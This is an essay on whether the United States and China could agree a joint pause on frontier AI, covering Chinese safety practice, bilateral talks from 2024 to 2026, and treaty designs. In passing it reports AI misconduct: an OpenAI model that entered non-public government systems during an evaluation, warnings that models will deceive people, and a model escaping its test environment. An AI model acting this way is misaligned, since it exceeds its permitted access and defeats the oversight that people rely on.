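Chinese laboratories publish much less about safety than American ones. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* listed safety frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will handle dangerous capabilities, for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic also counted few published Chinese safety evaluations. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee caution, though. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judged that the American frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

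Graylin's contacts suggest that a habit of secrecy does not fully explain the difference. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with regulations, which mostly concern content, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American chip controls make safety worse because companies short of compute test less thoroughly. That may be partly true of large evaluations, but the argument also benefits companies that want more chips, and writing and publishing a safety framework takes hardly any compute.

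The benchmark run by CAICT, a state tester, included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". However, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the May 2025 update reported only how often models made things up, which all 15 did more than 10% of the time. On 10 February 2026 CAICT released a second version that covers frontier risks. Companies choose whether to register for its assessments, so the most worrying models could be left out.

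Concordia AI publishes results from its monitoring platform, which *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 Chinese and Western developers. When Concordia AI launched a second version on 19 July 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The newsletter reported in September that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, a precaution American companies also use. A staged release slows the spread of a finished model but leaves the developer free to train the next one.

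### The scientists who warn and the scientists who want to press on

Some of China's most senior scientists have warned about AI as strongly as any in the West. In June 2025 Andrew Yao said that models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another leader of the Association, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that year that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

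MIRI puts Xue Lan in the same group but quotes milder remarks from him. On the panel with Sanders, Xue complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. ChinaTalk's *Where Does China Stand in the AI* translates a discussion in which Zhang Hongjiang, a Chinese computer scientist, suggested that developers should perhaps spend 10 or 15% of their research money on safety, because AI might lead to human extinction. He compared AI with nuclear power, where he had heard the figure was 95%.

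Other senior scientists reject a slowdown. On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman each published an essay about slowing down, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks the next day, and Faisal (2026) gives a detailed account in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. At the same forum Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than a few company chiefs. He suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and freedom to innovate.

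Both men left more room for restraint than the headlines suggest. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, the systems that advocates of a pause fear most. Civil aviation is also stricter than Gong's summary implies. Regulators ground an aircraft type they believe is unsafe, and they don't let a new type carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe. A government that treated frontier models this way would sometimes stop them.

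Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, identified timing as the weak point in Gao's proposal. He warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, regulators could apply Gao's restrictions only after a dangerous system existed. This risk is the main argument for stopping before the point of danger, although Xue is not known to have drawn that conclusion.

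Kanchwala (2026) is headlined *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development*, but the speakers were advisers, and the forum made no rules. Xinhua's report on the forum did not mention the disagreement. It quoted Shen Xiangyang, council chairman of the host university, as saying that the question for AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do.

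Neither camp can prove that it caused a policy. Those who warn of catastrophe can point to the Association, the loss-of-control principle TC260 added seven months after the Association's launch, and Xi's speech in July 2026. Singer and colleagues thought as early as June 2025 that Xi's language suggested the group was influencing the leadership. The Association's leaders include Zeng, who had already signed the pause letter, so asking for a pause did not disqualify him from a government-supported role. Yet none of this has produced a binding limit on frontier development.

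Chinese policy supports those who want to press on, from the AI+ campaign to TC260's "first priority", but they may be following it more than shaping it. China would almost certainly still be promoting AI without Gao and Gong. It would probably have no Association without Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, and officials would have less to say about loss of control. So the cautious scientists have probably made more difference, though mainly to institutions and vocabulary.

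### Reading opinion in a censored debate

Censorship makes it hard to know how many people agree with either camp. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warns against taking such enthusiasm at face value. The authorities have deleted articles that asked for access to foreign AI tools and suspended the social media account of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised surveillance. They have also dismantled most of the independent groups that might turn private worry into a campaign.

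People in China can still criticise AI on permitted subjects such as fraud and job losses, especially if they present the criticism as a contribution to good governance. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes academics and engineers who doubt the economic benefits and criticise provinces for competing wastefully, and argues that the Party is increasingly taking their concerns into account. The range of permitted opinion looks narrower on foreign policy. In one week of September 2026, experts told the state newspaper Global Times that no "winner" could escape AI's risks (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*) and that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). A Chinese expert can voice either opinion safely,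 but it might not be safe to demand that China stop training frontier models.

The lack of a Chinese pause movement is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese people want. Gao's view matches official policy, so he could have expressed it whether or not he held it strongly. Zeng's view is riskier to express, so it is better evidence of what he thinks. But outsiders cannot tell whether he speaks for a handful of colleagues or for many who prefer to keep quiet.

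### Would the Party restrain AI to protect itself?

Amodei expects the Party to slow Chinese AI somewhat for its own protection. The Party has the power to do so. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale.

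China also has reasons to worry about AI. Chatbots can produce political content that censors dislike, and automation could put many people out of work. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled that a company had illegally dismissed a man after AI took over much of his job, and a Beijing arbitration commission decided a similar case the same way. One ChinaFile contributor sees a conflict between Xi's top economic priority, innovation, and his top security priority, stability.

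In each of these cases, however, the state restrained something other than the growth of AI capability. The courts protected workers while leaving companies free to use AI, and the Manus decision kept a company in Chinese hands. Loke points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all appeared under the 2023 content rules. By then the State Council had told regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring honest innovation. The agencies softened the companions rule between its draft and final versions, which suggests that they still take this approach.

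AI also strengthens the Party. Wang describes how it helps censors to recognise coded language and catch posts before they spread, and helps propagandists to tailor messages to different audiences. The police use it to find people who might organise. These gains give the Party good reason to control the companies that build AI, but little reason to want them to build less.

Beijing's support for open models is further evidence against Amodei's expectation. TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot keep safeguards in place on an open model, and the same applies to political controls. If the Party feared uncontrolled AI above all else, it would probably have stopped companies from publishing their best models by now.

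China may soon limit foreign access to its most capable AI models. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meeting technology companies to discuss such limits, including on some unreleased models. But laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. He suggests that they may not have heard of the plan, that officials may have disagreed about it, or that it may have been narrower than a general ban on publishing weights.

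Even a strict version would be weak evidence that China is willing to pause. Beijing would be keeping a valuable technology from foreigners, as Washington does with chips, and Chinese companies could keep improving their models in private. It would show that the state can make laboratories hold back a finished product, a power it would need to enforce a pause. But forgoing training altogether is a much larger sacrifice.

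The Party would have a stronger motive to join a pause if it came to see loss of control as a threat to its own rule. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, it gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. That was before the incidents of July 2026, and TC260 used more urgent language two months after them. Chinese regulators have mostly acted against harms they could already see, so a serious escape by a Chinese model would probably do more to change their priorities than warnings from American companies.

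## What the United States and China have agreed so far

A joint pause would need both governments to accept the same commitments, so their agreements with each other are a better test than what either says alone. Between May 2024 and November 2026, they held a round of official AI talks in Geneva, made a joint commitment about nuclear weapons and discussed AI around three summits. Neither offered to limit what its companies may build in that time.

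### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and now at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation.

The two sides published separate accounts of their talks. The Americans said they had discussed safety and risk management and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. Neither announced a commitment, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

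On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the commitment. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, a phrase from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

The Lima commitment is the clearest the two countries have made on AI, because it names a specific decision, the use of nuclear weapons, that must stay under human control. Neither country gave up much by making it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and no nuclear power is known to want software to launch its missiles. The leaders provided no way of checking the commitment, and it does not affect the models that companies train.

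Four months before Lima, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. China was therefore willing to endorse a principle about nuclear weapons while refusing to discuss limits on them, and it could easily do the same with AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side could gain by striking first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* shows that the two governments used the phrase differently. The White House emphasised trade and called two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said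 the relationship included keeping competition within "proper limits".

Because of that difference, an American official can endorse strategic stability and still tighten controls on AI chips, while a Chinese official can argue that the controls go beyond proper limits and so break the agreement.

The May meeting in Beijing did less for AI than the one in September, when the two countries made their concrete arrangements. Ten days after the Beijing meeting, scholars at Fudan University wrote that it had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue, and they called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the two meetings.

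### Washington, September 2026: one agreement in two vocabularies

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI talks alongside consultations on the economy and trade. AI thus had the attention of a senior cabinet member, though his main business with China was tariffs.

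Trump played down expectations on the morning of 24 September, when he wrote that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post. Trump meant leaving the rules alone, although his words taken literally would describe a pause. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.

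Xi sounded more open to limits. He said at the White House that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). He also proposed that they jointly guard against misuse of AI.

The White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI.

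| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second measure | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
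| Joint action against misuse | None | None |
| Limits on development | None | None |

The two passages are so alike that officials probably negotiated one text and each side then put in its own vocabulary. According to Berkowitz, the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the term, according to the headline of CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and the State Council kept writing "AI".

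Having two names is harmless in a dialogue but would cause problems in a treaty. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has yet built, so a limit on "SI" could apply to every chatbot under Trump's definition and to no existing system under the researchers'.

The difference between "by" and "in" is smaller, though the American "by" would allow an earlier meeting. Both governments referred to the *next* exchange, so they presumably counted the talks before the summit as the first.

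CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports that the governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. It found no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### What Bessent expects, and what nobody has settled

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to use the new channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

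Talks on testing would be the most useful part of the agenda for a future pause, because two countries cannot limit dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure them. But this was an American agenda, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority over decisions.

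Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the idea to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

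An incident in June 2026 shows how hard the threshold is to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese defenders would have seen an intrusion coming from an American company, and a quick message from Washington might have prevented retaliation. But the White House could have passed on only what OpenAI told it, and only after OpenAI noticed the intrusion.

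Governments will be tempted to set a high threshold, because a low one would produce many alerts, each revealing something about what the sender's models can do and how its laboratories fail. But a high threshold would leave out incidents like the Australian one, which the other side could easily misread even though it did little damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those.

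The incident channel would help with only part of what a joint pause needs. Each government uses it to report its own accidents, usually after they happen, so neither would learn from it that the other had started a large training run. Several years of honest use would still help, because each government would find out whether the other's warnings were true and complete.

As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit two days later does not mention a session of the dialogue.

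### Shenzhen: guardrails on one side's word

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

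The official Chinese account does not mention the "minimum guardrails" that Trump described. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the State Council published on its website, Xi says the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, whereas it reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their broader relationship. The claim about guardrails therefore rests on Trump's own description, which commits neither country to anything specific.

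The next day Bessent described a more definite result. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

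The broadest of those versions covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target. The narrowest covers only the start of a major operation, which no army is likely to leave to software. Bessent did not say in either version what "involved" requires, so the word could apply even to an officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in an hour and has little control over them.

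The Lima commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but it required human *control*, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more but requires less. The public account of it comes from an American official, and Xinhua's report on the meeting does not mention it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

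Bessent may have overstated a friendly exchange, or Beijing may have preferred to avoid a public promise about its army. Xi probably accepted the general principle in conversation, since it fits both the Lima commitment and his usual statements about human control. The two sides are much less likely to have agreed on a text.

That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's main subjects as nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts, and AI is not among them. The declaration may have left out a Chinese-American understanding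 because Russia was also a party to it, but a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted it well.

### The United States as a possible holdout

A joint pause needs the United States even more than it needs China, because American companies lead in frontier AI and have most of the compute. The holdout argument assumes that China would refuse to stop, but if the United States refused, China would have the same reason to stay out that American opponents of a pause give now.

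Four days after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. He said the United States was ahead of China and all other countries and that he wanted to "keep it that way", according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax" and pointed to the Justice Department as an existing guardrail. The same day, Chinese state media reported the opposite message in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

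Going by his statements, Trump would set both probabilities in the two-player example, *p* and *q*, close to zero. A government with those beliefs races whatever its rival does. Better ways of checking on China would not change that government's decision, because it sees no danger that a joint pause would remove.

Bessent accepts that some risks are shared, but he too wants to keep the lead. After Shenzhen he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. It probably helps against hackers, because defenders with stronger models can find and repair flaws first. But it does nothing to stop an American model from escaping its test environment, which is one of the accidents the incident channel is for.

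Bessent's case is also weaker against a joint pause than against a pause by the United States alone, because if both countries stopped at their present levels, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the pause held. His September claim that China would not pause has not been tested. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

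Republican leaders in Congress make the same argument. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the country did not need a moratorium and that heavy regulation would mean "we'll lose the race to China".

### The chip rule and its timing

The US Commerce Department announced its new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The limits took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The timing suggested that talking about AI safety would not bring Beijing relief from chip controls.

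Domestic politics may explain the timing as well as diplomacy does. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with a businesswoman. The New York Times reported that American security services suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised. But the affair made it harder to argue in Washington for selling China more chips. AsiaOne reports that Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions but played them down after Shenzhen.

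Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese customers had ordered few, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, Beijing is already preparing to do without American chips, and an offer to sell more H200s would matter less to Beijing than Washington might think.

The rule did not stop the summit. Xi had criticised protectionism in a speech the day before, but at the meeting, according to Xinhua, he only asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. In 2024 China suspended arms-control talks over a dispute about Taiwan. Its restraint in Shenzhen suggests that Beijing now values contact with Washington more than it did then, though trade benefits probably account for much of that.

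### A channel without an offer

The American position may change. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, hoped to return to stalled bipartisan legislation after the November midterm elections, in which his party lost ground. Trump expected no guardrails in September but endorsed minimal ones eight weeks later. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation meant to hold the technology back and would not allow it.

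Chinese leaders have been more willing than Trump to speak of boundaries, but they can do so without risk while he refuses to consider limits, because nobody in Washington will ask them to stop training a model. Trump can say that China also wants to leave AI alone without having to find out whether it does. Both governments have accepted talks, alerts and a principle about human control, but neither has named anything it would stop building if the other stopped too. The record therefore gives no good reason to single out China as the holdout, but it does not show that China would join a pause either.

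Either government could now use the dialogue to propose a limit on AI capability. Its scope, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to include a limit on training, and the two presidents have discussed the subject themselves. Before September, officials would first have had to agree to meet.

The dialogue is still fragile. The earlier Geneva talks ended after one round, and the present dialogue is part of a trade package whose tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A dispute over tariffs could end the AI talks before officials have agreed on what counts as an incident. Regular meetings of technical staff, scheduled separately from the trade talks, would make that less likely.

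## Terms on which China might accept a pause

Any proposal for a joint pause has to deal with the American lead. If both countries stopped at today's levels, the United States would stay several months ahead for as long as the pause lasted. The pause would prevent China from catching up and the United States from extending its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are also the most likely to make Washington reject a deal. But Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

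The earlier two-player example shows when this problem rules out a deal. A decisive lead was worth 10 to a country, parity 5 and a catastrophe −40. Suppose Washington expects a race to end 9 to 1 in its favour, while Beijing expects to catch up and finish at 5 each. If both see no risk of catastrophe, Washington wants at least 9 from a pause and Beijing at least 5, but they have only 10 to share. If both put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 10%, Washington would accept anything above 4.1 and Beijing anything above 0.5, so most ways of dividing the 10 would satisfy both. A deal becomes possible once both put the risk above about 4%.

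The United States and China may disagree about how risky it is to race. If Washington puts the risk at 15% and Beijing at 2%, Beijing will reject a pause that freezes the American lead, with payoffs of 3 for China and 7 for the United States, because it expects 4.1 from racing. Both would accept a pause that gives them 5 each. Better terms for Beijing can therefore partly make up for its lower estimate of the risk.

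The terms also affect the risk of a *breakout*, in which one country returns to full-speed development while the other is still pausing. With the lead frozen at 7 to 3, China gains from a breakout unless it estimates the risk of catastrophe from a single racing country at above 14%. For the United States, the threshold is 6%. An equal split would make both thresholds 10%, so China would be less likely to break out and the United States more likely. Some concessions, such as chips, would also make a breakout faster.

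### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council. Other states with influence over AI might join the council later, but the drafters want few parties to have the power to change the rules.

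The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban research that makes general-purpose models stronger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so capability would keep rising under a limit on compute alone. People could keep using existing models, and companies could develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would monitor every large concentration of AI chips.

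China would get an equal seat and would no longer be the main target of American pressure. Export controls, sanctions and visa bans would fall mainly on states outside the coalition. If sanctions failed to stop a project, the coalition could go as far as disrupting it. States that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The drafters think an American pause alone would gain about six months, and a pact between the two powers alone perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they consider the pressure on outsiders necessary.

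That pressure would be awkward for Beijing, because Beijing would be helping Washington hold back some of the countries that signed up to China's own AI organisation in July 2026.

Part of the American lead would survive the treaty for some time, though Scher and colleagues list its loss among the treaty's drawbacks. The United States would immediately lose the ability to widen its lead, but American companies could keep using their existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is already over the limit, and the leading American models probably took many times more. Chinese companies could not legally train equivalents of those models, so Beijing would have good reason to ask for a higher limit or for access to the American models.

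### Letting the lead go before the pause

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, addresses the problem by letting the lead shrink first. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive.

In Gan's summary of the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that the deal begins with a shorter halt. The two countries declare their compute, stop training, negotiate the rules and then resume with open algorithms.

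Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so by 2035 there should be little lead left for a pause to freeze. China would also help run the joint regulator, which the post calls the linchpin of the plan. China and the United States would both audit the licensed data centres that hold the chips.

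Beijing would not have to give up growth either. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox say the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". This may be the plan's best selling point for a government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth.

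Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the plan's greatest weakness. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, and a country that broke the deal could use them all at once to improve AI. For someone who thinks a race is 99% likely to kill everyone, a breakout much faster than that race would add little risk. But someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to slow any race, might think the stockpile makes the world more dangerous.

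The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can disable the other's AI chips if it accepts losing its own. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* says the aim is to let both countries take their time without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

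Plan A gives China nearly everything it could want on the American lead, so it looks very hard to sell in Washington, where officials are still trying to keep Chinese companies away from American chips in Malaysia. It is also incomplete as a bargain. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan gives details on making compute visible and on the stalemate but has no real procedure for making decisions. If the two governments disagreed in 2038 about whether a new training method was safe, being able to destroy each other's chips would not settle the question.

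### How the pause would end

China would be much more likely to accept second place for five years than indefinitely. The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. The limits held for more than a decade, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed this treaty and others on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. None set out conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with how a dissatisfied member could leave.

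Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed on a limit on training compute, and uses four criteria to compare seven triggers for relaxing it. The criteria are accuracy (how well a trigger shows that the danger has passed), verifiability (how easily the parties can agree that it has been met), how much freedom of action it leaves each state, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

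| Trigger for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
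| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke judges conditions for ending a pause first by accuracy, then by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Only progress in safety scores high on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and companies that want to restart would work hard to pass whatever test the parties chose. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer.

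Finke therefore recommends a combination in which the limit would apply from the first day and last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, because the main worry was that a country outside the agreement would catch up. The clause would work less well for China if the United States left. Chinese companies would have four months to prepare, but they would probably need seven to nine months to catch up even if American companies stood still. Beijing would therefore want the United States to give much longer notice than China.

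The MIRI draft would make China wait far longer. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had built a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed with caution. Meeting these conditions could take decades. That standard is reasonable if one thinks the danger is extreme, but a government that doubts the danger would expect to spend those decades in second place.

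### What the two sides could trade

The safest concessions make a pause more valuable to China without making a breakout easier.

One possible term is a say in the governing body, which would give China equal status with the United States and a formal place to raise complaints instead of acting on them alone. America's allies and many poorer countries would object to a council of only the two powers, and Beijing itself has called for developing countries to have more say. A Chinese veto over restarting could also lead the United States to walk out if Washington became convinced that continuing was safe and Beijing kept refusing.

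Sharing safety research would benefit both countries, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans too. In Gan's model, a pause can last about a third longer if both countries do verified safety research, because this makes cooperation more valuable and a breakout less tempting. The usual objection is that some safety methods also make models more capable. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing to share tests and findings about failures before sharing training methods, rather than publishing everything, as Plan A would.

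Sharing the benefits of existing models would address the American lead more directly. If Chinese hospitals and factories could use the best American models, China would lose less by being unable to train its own. American companies would gain customers, but security officials would object that the Chinese army might gain access too. The models could also speed up Chinese AI research, which would make a breakout somewhat easier unless the American companies kept the weights and could cut off access.

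A fixed end date would reassure Beijing that second place was temporary, and it would make cheating less attractive in the early years, when waiting is an easy alternative. Advocates of a long pause would object that it might end before safety methods were ready. Finke warns that companies that expect no renewal would spend the last years preparing to restart. The danger would then be greatest just before the deadline, when both sides had large stocks of chips and little reason to hold back. A scheduled review could be safer, but only if the limit stayed in place until both sides agreed to lift it. Beijing might see that as the indefinite wait it wanted to avoid.

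Taiwan is a harder issue, because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips and Beijing has already suspended arms-control talks over it once. Neither Taiwan's government nor Congress would accept an AI treaty that made the island's status part of the bargain. The United States and China might be able to agree on something narrower, with both promising not to attack or blockade the chip plants and each receiving a declared share of their output. The guaranteed share would ease Beijing's fear of being cut off, though American supporters of export controls would dislike it. The agreement would also remove one way to break out of the pause, since a country that seized the plants could make uncounted chips.

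A common limit on compute would spare Beijing the embarrassment of agreeing to permanent inferiority. If the limit applied only to training runs, however, the United States would still have several times as many chips and could break out of the pause faster. Equalising the stock of chips would remove that advantage, but American companies would object strongly because they would have to idle or hand over hardware they had paid for. Equality would not necessarily make the pause more stable. Gan calculates that an agreement between equals holds only if a cheat would need a lead of about seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage. If three months were enough in hacking, for instance, two equal countries would each have to fear that the other would quickly break out.

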